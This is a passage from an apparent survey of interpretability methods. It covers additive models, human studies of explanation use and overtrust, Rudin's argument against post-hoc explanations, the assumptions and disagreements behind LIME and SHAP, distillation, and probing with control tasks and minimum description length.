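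Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962. This is good evidence that the strengths follow the labels, but it doesn't rule out leakage, since a concept can match its label and still carry extra information. In another test, a language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fit its name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many of the words are off topic and 4 means most of them fit. People have also checked the names against typical words from the labeled text, but not against the directions inside Steerling.

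The additive layer appears to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 percent for LLaMA 2 7B and 60.0 percent for LLaMA 3 8B, both of which took more computing power to train. These are old, small models, so the comparison does not show how much the layer would reduce performance in a leading model today.

An auditor can also test a concept by changing it. Editing the concept's strength inside the layer must change the logits by the calculated amount, because the final step is linear. Madsen and colleagues tried a harder test, adding a concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers to make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried. A language model rated the results for 72 concepts on scales from 0 to 2.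 Adding the direction scored 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for writing quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59.

Madsen and colleagues say the model responded weakly because it had never encountered such changes during training. They added short training phases that rewarded the model for responding to these changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. The additive layer guarantees how a concept affects the final step, but the team had to train the rest of the network to respond to the concept.

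## How much complexity a reader can use

A neural basis model that includes pairs of features can have 1,431 heat maps. A person could look at all of them, but only experiments with people can show whether that person would learn what the model does.

Many of these experiments measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. Researchers give people the explanation and a new case, ask what the model will predict, and compare the guess with the model's actual prediction:

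simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess|

If a model values an apartment at $1.1 million and a person guesses that its estimate will be $900,000, the simulation error is $200,000. Measuring this error is a looser test than Lipton's strict standard, which requires that a person could step through every calculation. People with a low simulation error can predict what the model will do, but they may not know when it is wrong.

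### The number of terms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four online experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment. For some people, the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while for others it used all eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The two models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

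In the first experiment, people who saw two weights were the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw eight were the worst, behind even the people who saw none, and their own price estimates had the largest errors. The second experiment gave similar results. The researchers had not planned this comparison. The eight-weight model also subtracted money for each additional room, which may have confused people, so the number of weights may not be the only cause.

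People may prefer a short, incomplete explanation to a long, complete one. Wang and colleagues asked 57 students to rate how easy several models were to understand. A model with six readable contributions and a black-box remainder that supplied 10 percent of the prediction scored about as well as a linear model with seven features and better than one with 14. The rating fell when the remainder supplied 40 percent, and some students called that version vague and less trustworthy. The survey shows that a small remainder didn't bother the students, but it didn't test whether they understood the model, since they never had to predict an output or find a mistake.

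These two studies used models with 2 to 14 features, so they can't show how people would cope with the pneumonia model's 46 graphs, let alone a thousand pair tables.

### The form of each term

Two explanations with the same number of features can differ in how easy they are to use, depending on whether they are made of weights, curves, rules or tree branches. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared these forms as post-hoc explanations of neural networks. They trained simpler models to imitate each network, then measured how well the simpler models predicted the real outcomes.

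On three of five datasets, the most accurate explanation included interactions. For bicycle rentals, an additive explanation had a typical error of 0.98, and adding pairwise interactions reduced it to 0.60. The network's own error was 0.38. On the pneumonia data and a credit dataset, pairwise interactions made almost no difference, and decision trees did worse than additive explanations.

Tan and colleagues then tested explanations of the bicycle network on 50 people, either doctoral students in technical fields or college-educated people who had taken a machine learning course. Each person used one explanation to answer six questions, such as how predicted demand changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees.

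| Explanation | Typical error | Described the daily peaks | Calculated the change | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five curves | 1.07 | 75% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Tree with four levels | 1.16 | 0% | 25% | 17.5 |
| Two curves | 1.14 | 57% | 14% | 7.2 |
| Tree with two levels | 1.30 | 0% | 100% | 6.2 |
| Two weights | 1.54 | 0% | 83% | 5.2 |
| Five rules | 1.47 | 67% | 0% | 14.9 |

Nobody who used a tree noticed that demand peaks in the morning and again in the late afternoon. Both peaks are easy to see on a curve for the hour, but they are split across the branches in a tree. The small tree was better for exact calculations, perhaps because people could follow two short paths and compare the numbers at the end instead of estimating heights on a graph. The two weights also made calculation easy, but everyone who saw them thought that demand simply rises with the hour.

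Judging by the percentages, the groups were small, with 12 people for each of the first two explanations, 7 for each of the next two and 6 for each of the last two. The data also contained an error that made demand look lower in spring than in winter. Four people who saw five curves found it, compared with one who saw the larger tree. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about a third of the time. The difference in noticing the peaks, nine people against none, is far too large to attribute to chance.

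Tan and colleagues conclude that practitioners made better use of additive explanations, even though non-additive ones tend to be more accurate. However, participants never saw the most accurate explanations. The five curves had a lower error than the four-level tree. A tree with 64 leaves was more accurate than either, but the researchers left it out because it was too hard to read. They also didn't test the version with pair tables. The study is good evidence that curves are easier to use than a tree of similar accuracy, but it doesn't show whether designers should add pair tables.

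Other studies suggest that people find interactions difficult in any format. The 25 people in the CALM study often misread both heat maps and conditional curves. Yet *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports that they got 83 percent right on five warm-up questions, which used conditional curves from a synthetic model. A simple practice example can evidently make a format seem much easier than it is on real data. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that displays interactions by narrowing a graph to cases similar to the one under study. Its testers had a lot of experience with machine learning but still found the display of interaction effects the hardest part to understand.

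A designer can also look for a more readable model among equally accurate ones. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) considers how to choose between such GAMs to suit an individual user's needs. This could help, but the easiest curve to read may not be the right one, as with the smooth spline curve for the P/F ratio.

### Misplaced confidence

People can read an explanation correctly and still trust the model too much. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected the price less than people who didn't.

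| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

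Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people could also see their guess of the model's prediction while estimating the price. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed a high number, which may have pulled their own estimate upward. Being able to simulate the model well may therefore have made the error harder to correct. The last two experiments suggest simple remedies, such as asking people for their own estimate first and flagging unusual cases.

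The weights didn't improve people's decisions about ordinary apartments either. People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People shown a model's two weights followed its predictions no more closely than people shown only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

Data scientists make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining a model that predicted income from census data. Six used an EBM's graphs, and the other five used SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values for a black box's predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age, which produced a spike like the ones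 that filled-in values caused in the intensive-care data.

Only four of the 11 people questioned the spike. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who used the EBM's graphs answered more factual questions correctly than those who used SHAP, and found the task less demanding. The two groups saw different underlying models, though these were about equally accurate. Some participants in each group saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This made people less confident in the model but didn't significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. About two thirds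 of all participants rated their model favorably for deployment.

Across both tools, about 2 percent of participants accurately described what the score on a single feature's graph measured (for the EBM, a contribution in log-odds), and nearly half didn't understand it at all. People can evidently find the highest point of a curve without knowing what its height means. Participants with more machine learning experience read the graphs more accurately and were more cautious about deployment, so training might help, though a correlation can't establish that.

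The problem also occurs outside machine learning teams. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a 2021 study of more than 1,500 people found that explanations made them more likely to accept an AI system's decisions even when the decisions were wrong.

Some faults are invisible even to a careful reader. Tan and colleagues compared several ways to draw one curve per feature for the same neural network. On loan data, curves trained to imitate the network had a typical error of 2.35. Curves made by averaging Shapley values had an error of 5.10, although the graphs have the same format. In another test, they doubled the number of bicycle rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained the network. A bump appeared in the temperature curve, as it should, but also in the curve for how warm the air feels, because the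 two features are almost perfectly correlated. A reader who saw only the second curve could not tell where the bump came from.

These experiments only partly resemble a real audit. Participants in the apartment studies were paid a flat fee of $2.50 or less for a series of quick estimates, while an auditor has more time and a reason to look for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms, which they point out would have been much harder with a black box. The weights distracted participants from an error but helped the researchers find it, because the researchers were looking for one. The experiments also involved fairly simple mistakes in models and data, so they don't show whether readers could find a rule that a model's builder had tried to hide.

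### When a language model reads the graphs

If people have trouble reading graphs, a language model could read them on their behalf, and there is some demand for this. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. According to the 2025 survey of explainable AI, these users were unhappy with static explanations and wanted to ask questions in ordinary language.

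*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes a system in which a language model summarizes a GAM one graph at a time, then combines the summaries into a description of the whole model. This lets it cover hundreds of features without exceeding its context window. In one test, GPT-4 correctly found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. At that rate, it would make about six mistakes on the pneumonia model's 46 graphs. Newer language models would probably make fewer, but the test didn't measure whether people understood the GAM better with GPT-4's help.

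Relying on the summary instead of the graphs restarts the regress. The GAM was readable, so nobody needed a second tool to explain it. The summary comes from a black box, so a person needs a reason to trust it.

The regress is easier to stop here than with an opaque tool, because the graphs are still available. A person can compare a sentence about the age curve with the curve itself, and a short program can find the largest jump in a lookup table without error. Explanations of why a curve has its shape are harder to check. A language model might correctly explain the asthma curve, but it would have to draw on its training, not the graph. The pneumonia model is also well known, so a language model could repeat the published explanation without reading the graph properly. Researchers could test for this by changing the curve or swapping the feature names, as Kaur and colleagues did with people,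 and checking whether the summary changes to match.

A summary of a post-hoc explanation requires more trust. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system for energy data in which SHAP and LIME explain a neural network and a language model puts their results into words. The language model receives information including the network's prediction and a ranked list of the most influential features, but not the plots. The system is meant for people who can't interpret those plots, so they can't easily use them to check the text. Even an accurate summary would repeat any mistake SHAP or LIME made about the network.

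## Interpretable models or explanations after the fact

Mistakes like these have led some researchers to reject post-hoc explanations for any decision with serious consequences. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for this view. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that should reproduce most of what a black box does.
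2. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So as long as people still need the black box, its explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
4. People don't know which explanations are wrong, so they cannot trust any of them, and they cannot trust the black box either.
5. For high-stakes decisions, organizations should therefore use inherently interpretable models.

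Step 2 is right, as the EBM illustrates: once its lookup tables exist, nobody needs its trees.

Step 4 is weaker, because an approximation can be useful if its user knows how large the error is and where it occurs. Rudin points out that an explanation which agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, but anyone who can run both models can see where they disagree. Suppose the auditor's loan formula makes the same decision as the bank's network for 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the 100 disagreements all fall among the 150 applicants closest to the cutoff. The formula then matches the network on all 850 clear cases but on only a third of the close ones, so it is a good summary of how the bank treats most applicants but no use to someone appealing a narrow refusal.

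Rudin's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

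Running COMPAS on invented defendants who differ only in race would show whether it uses race directly, but outsiders may not be able to run this test on a commercial product. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

Complexity causes practical problems too. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1 percent of them incorrectly and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A separate explanation model also gives people a second model to troubleshoot. Rudin notes that a list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County.

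### Whether a good interpretable model exists

Rudin's conclusion depends on finding an interpretable model that is accurate enough. She argues that this is often possible with structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which improved predictions significantly.

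She also gives a theoretical reason, based on the Rashomon effect. If the set of nearly equally accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. This doesn't guarantee that a particular dataset has a simple, accurate model, and the EBM's results on the TabArena benchmark suggest that many datasets don't. An organization therefore has to test Rudin's claim on its own data.

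One of her policy proposals would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### What counts as interpretable

A rule like that needs a definition of "interpretable", and Lipton doubts that the word refers to a single property. He considers whether a person could step through a model's calculations, whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and whether people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution.

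A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. To perform as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs thousands of inputs that engineers build from the raw data. Its training is well understood, but those inputs may mean little to a reader. The deep network may use inputs anyone can recognize, but nobody can predict how its training will turn out. Lipton adds that people meet none of these standards, since they explain their decisions without knowing how their brains produced them.

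In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) accepts that interpretability takes different forms but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works. People understand a linear model because a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. They understand a small decision tree because its questions divide all possible cases into a few groups. For each type of model, we can state clearly what a person can grasp and how.

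Räz finds that models become harder to interpret with more inputs, more parameters or branches, more complicated curves, and more complex interactions. A model can be simple in one of these respects and complex in another, so there is no single scale. A GAM allows almost any curve but no interactions, while a small tree can combine several features and still be easy to follow. Deep networks are hard to interpret in all four respects.

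This reply is enough for practical purposes. A regulator doesn't need a general definition to require one curve per feature and at most ten pair tables. Lipton himself says that if a model has some form of transparency, "this can be shown directly". For example, an auditor can confirm that a GAM has no interactions by looking at its formula. People who offer a post-hoc explanation, by contrast, need to state its purpose and provide evidence that the explanation achieves it.

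### The choices inside LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, so they don't have to describe the whole model. Both methods require choices that affect the explanation.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the black box on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The user must choose how far from the original the copies can be, or accept the software's default. In the additive loan model, for example, the first late payment takes off ten points, the second takes off two, and later ones take off none. For an applicant with two late payments, a line fitted to copies with one to three late payments falls by 1 point per payment. A line fitted to copies with zero to four falls by 2.6 points per payment, if all copies count equally. Both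 lines describe the same curve correctly, but over different ranges.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. If an applicant's features are revealed to the model one at a time, each one can change the average prediction. The size of the change depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. SHAP fills in the features not yet revealed with values from a background group. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the group's average prediction.

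For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. With automatic binning switched off, LIME's value for a feature is roughly the effect of raising that feature by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. The standard deviations here are $20,000 for income, 0.2 for the debt ratio and 1 for late payments. The next table shows both methods applied to the applicant who scored 38 under the bank's original formula.

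| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Group average | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +0.5 | 40 | 44 | +10 | −2 |
| Debt ratio | −40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −8 | −4 |
| Late payments | −6 | 2 | 0.5 | −6 | −9 |

LIME and SHAP rank the features in opposite orders and give income opposite signs, but neither result is wrong. LIME's value for income is positive because more income would raise the score, while SHAP's is negative because this applicant's income is slightly below the background group's average. If that average were $30,000, the SHAP value for income would change from −2 to +5.

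Another choice is how to fill in the missing facts when features are related. Suppose a model gives 10 points to people with several past arrests and 0 to everyone else, and ignores race. Half of all people have several arrests, but the share is 60 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, which are the same size. For a member of group A with several arrests, the average predictions are:

| Facts revealed | Arrests filled in from group A | Arrests filled in from everyone |
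|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Race | 6 | 5 |
| Arrests | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, revealing race adds 1 point if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In the last column, its value is 0. The first method gives race some of the credit because race helps predict a person's arrests, even though the model doesn't use it. Rudin describes the same confusion in the dispute over COMPAS. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

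KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP that works with any model, fills in the features it leaves out with values from everyone in the dataset. That suits an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, but combining one person's age with another's work history can create people who could not exist. The explanation then depends partly on how the model behaves in those cases.

### How far the methods disagree

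*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

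How much explanation methods disagree depends on the task. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions of an image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which rank individual pixels, produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.001. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements in their work.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods measure different things. They conclude that every method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. This is good advice, but it helps most when the model is simple. Someone who has the loan formula can work out the LIME and SHAP answers and see why they differ, whereas someone with a black box has only two conflicting lists. Sarpong and Commey also mention that people can manipulate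 some explanations while hardly changing the model's predictions.

Even a single method can give different explanations of the same model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict income from US census data, then replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands without changing the forest. Patel computed explanations for 120 people before and after the replacement, and repeated them with different random samples to measure how much they varied by chance.

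The banding changed the predicted income category for at most 5.8 percent of people. For 45 to 94 percent, depending on the bands, the predicted category stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by an unusually large amount. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs. In four of the six tests, the effect of banding on LIME's raw values was no larger than this random variation.

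The order of the features hardly changed, so a reader who only wanted to know which ones mattered most would usually have reached the same conclusion. Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, banding the ages is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age, compared with a slightly different background group. The changed values are therefore correct for that person and background group, but a reader who sees only the value for age may not know which person and group it applies to.

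### One decomposition behind both approaches

Post-hoc explanations and additive models look like rivals, but Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, showed that Shapley values and GAMs are closely related. Behind the Shapley values lies a decomposition of the model into single-feature, pair and higher terms, much like functional ANOVA. A feature's Shapley value combines the terms that involve it:

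Shapley value of feature i = fᵢ + ½ × (its pair terms) + ⅓ × (its triple terms) + …

Shapley values split each interaction evenly among the features in it. In the earlier example of fever and low oxygen, the fever effect and the pure interaction are both +0.25 for a patient with both problems, so the Shapley value for fever is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. For a patient with a fever but normal oxygen, the interaction is −0.25, so the value is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The values for fever differ because the patients' oxygen levels differ, but a reader can't tell that from either number.

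Interactions can also cancel each other out. If a feature has no effect of its own but belongs to two pair terms worth +2 and −2, its Shapley value is zero. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

Bordt and von Luxburg define a series of explanations, n-Shapley values, that gradually separate these effects. The first is the ordinary Shapley value. The second reports pairs separately, the third adds triples, and the last gives every term in the decomposition. They prove that if a model has interactions among at most n features, the nth explanation recovers its terms exactly, provided missing feature values are filled in from everyone in the data. For a GAM without interactions, ordinary SHAP values should therefore lie on the model's curves. When they ran KernelSHAP on a GAM, the values fell almost exactly on the curve they examined.

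So SHAP is faithful to a model when the model needs no explanation, and it becomes less informative as interactions increase. A black box can be decomposed completely, but the result may be far too long to read. With the 46 features in the pneumonia data, the full decomposition has about 70 trillion possible terms. An additive explanation that keeps every term is exact but can be as hard to understand as the black box, which is a concrete example of Rudin's second step.

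It would also be hard to estimate. In tests on an artificial function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. When they used too few samples, false effects appeared among the simpler terms.

The number of interactions is an imperfect guide to how hard a model is to explain. A nearest-neighbor model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had very complex interactions in tests, but people can still understand its predictions by looking at those cases.

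### Replacing a black box with its student

An organization can train an additive model to imitate a black box and then use it instead of the black box. Machine learning researchers call this distillation, with the black box as the teacher and the additive model as the student. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) tried this with an EBM in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*.

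Their task was to control a Belgian offshore wind farm. The farm sells its expected output in advance, then pays or receives money for any difference from the schedule, depending on whether the difference helped balance the grid. The price is known only after each 15-minute period. Through trial and error in a simulation, a neural network learned when to produce more or less than planned. The researchers recorded its decisions and trained EBMs to copy them, then tested all the controllers on six months of historical data.

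| Controller | Share of variation in the network's decisions explained | Reduction in costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple price threshold | – | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels | 45% | 77% |
| EBM with 5 curves and 10 pair tables | 61% | 89% |
| EBM with 1 curve and 6 pair tables chosen with expert input | 57% | 82% |
| Neural network | 100% | 93% |

The smaller EBM would be a poor explanation of the neural network, since it misses 43 percent of the variation in the network's decisions. But it could replace the network. Its curve and tables show exactly how it would control the farm, though the saving would be 82 percent instead of 93. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would then no longer apply, because nobody would be using the black box.

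The black box was still useful because the data didn't include correct decisions for an EBM to learn from, so the network had to find good ones first.

The researchers sometimes put other goals ahead of copying the teacher more closely. The larger EBM tended to raise output when the farm had already produced more than planned. If this surplus came from a forecasting error, the rule would continue the error regardless of what the grid needed, so the researchers replaced the rule with a pair table that took the forecast error into account. When training the smaller EBM listed in the table, they also gave more weight to decisions with more money at stake. This lowered costs by about 8 percent compared with the same EBM trained without the weights, although both versions explained the same share of the network's decisions.

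Researchers can use the student to find behavior to check in the teacher. The price curve showed an unexpectedly sharp cut in output when the estimated price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour. Bruninx and colleagues confirmed that the neural network made the same cut, and found that the final price was especially likely to be negative when the estimate was in that range. They suspect that other companies' automatic controllers had not yet reacted at those prices.

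### Interpretable but secret

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid interpretable models, since competitors could copy them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a compromise in which a company uses an interpretable model but keeps it secret, and gives each person it turns down a true but narrow reason for the decision.

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. The lender could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also refuses older people with incomes that low. The method searches for extra conditions that make the stated reason apply to as few people in the data as possible, within a length limit. A competitor then needs more queries to reconstruct the model.

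The researchers call such reasons faithful because the lender could split its rule into two, one for younger applicants and one for older ones, without changing any decision. But the applicant could easily conclude that her age counted against her, even though the model never uses it. The smallest sufficient explanation would have mentioned only her income, and this method is designed to give her a less informative one. Her explanation resembles the misleading explanation of COMPAS that Rudin criticized, although hers at least includes the real reason.

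An auditor should not rely on these reasons to learn how a model works. For auditing, the proposal still has an advantage over a black box, because the company has a readable model that it could show to an auditor in confidence.

### When no readable model can do the job

All these alternatives assume that someone can build a readable model that does the task well enough. Nobody has built one for the work large language models do, such as writing software or answering open-ended questions. A ban on black boxes only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists would therefore not affect large language models. Lipton warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match human abilities on complex tasks.

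Rudin hopes that designers can build interpretability into neural networks too. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. The sum is readable, but an ordinary neural network still determines how similar the parts are. Steerling's concept layer has the same limitation.

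Post-hoc explanations are therefore hard to avoid for language models, but LIME and SHAP are poorly suited to providing them. If every word is a feature, a 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words that could interact, and the meaning of a sentence depends on such interactions. Both methods also use only a model's inputs and outputs, even when an auditor has access to the model and could examine its activations.

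## Probes and alignment maps: when a tool supplies the answer itself

One popular way to examine activations is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from an activation. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The auditor would:

1. Run the language model on sentences whose words linguists have already labeled, and save the activation for each word.
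2. Train the probe to predict each word's label from its activation, leaving the language model unchanged.
3. Measure how often the probe is right about words in new sentences.

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. High accuracy with either kind is supposed to show that the activation contains the labeled property.

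A probe can also be accurate because it works out the property itself. Suppose an activation contains only copies of two binary digits, and the auditor wants to know whether the target model has computed whether they match. A linear probe can be right about at most three of the four combinations, but a small neural network can be right about all four because it can compare the digits itself. The auditor would then credit the target model with a calculation that happened only in the probe.

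Real activations retain a lot of information about the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Like the tools in earlier sections, probes become harder to read as they grow more complex, and a complex probe's correct answers may also reveal nothing about the target model.

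### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They then compute the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

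They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech labels and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real labels but far better at memorizing random ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to ten hidden units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it slightly lowered this probe's selectivity. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe scored higher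 on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about the target model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to extract there.

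Accuracy on random labels may depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored about 94 percent on the real labels and 74 percent on the random ones. That 20-point gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Low selectivity is a good reason to doubt what a probe's accuracy shows, but it doesn't prove that the target model lacks the property.

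Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to test for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they must have picked up something besides position. Their average lead in AUC was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B activations and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B activations.

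### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to get a property out of an activation. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of one half and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. Without a probe, sending one of 45 labels takes about 5.5 bits per word.

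Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice's message has to cover that too:

total bits = bits to describe the probe + sum of −log₂ p over all the labels

A probe that has memorized thousands of arbitrary labels takes more bits to describe than one that follows a simple rule. Alice can also send Bob the labels without describing the probe directly. She sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without using a probe, then she and Bob each train the same probe on them. Alice uses it to encode the next batch, and Bob uses it to decode that batch. They retrain after every batch. If the probe can learn the property from a few examples, the whole message is short.

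Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo with a large neural probe. These are the results when the message includes the probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, yet they required a longer message to encode. At layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the random labels took more than five times as many bits. Training the probe in batches gave similar results. Message lengths stayed stable across ten probe designs, so researchers using this measure don't have to search for the right probe size.

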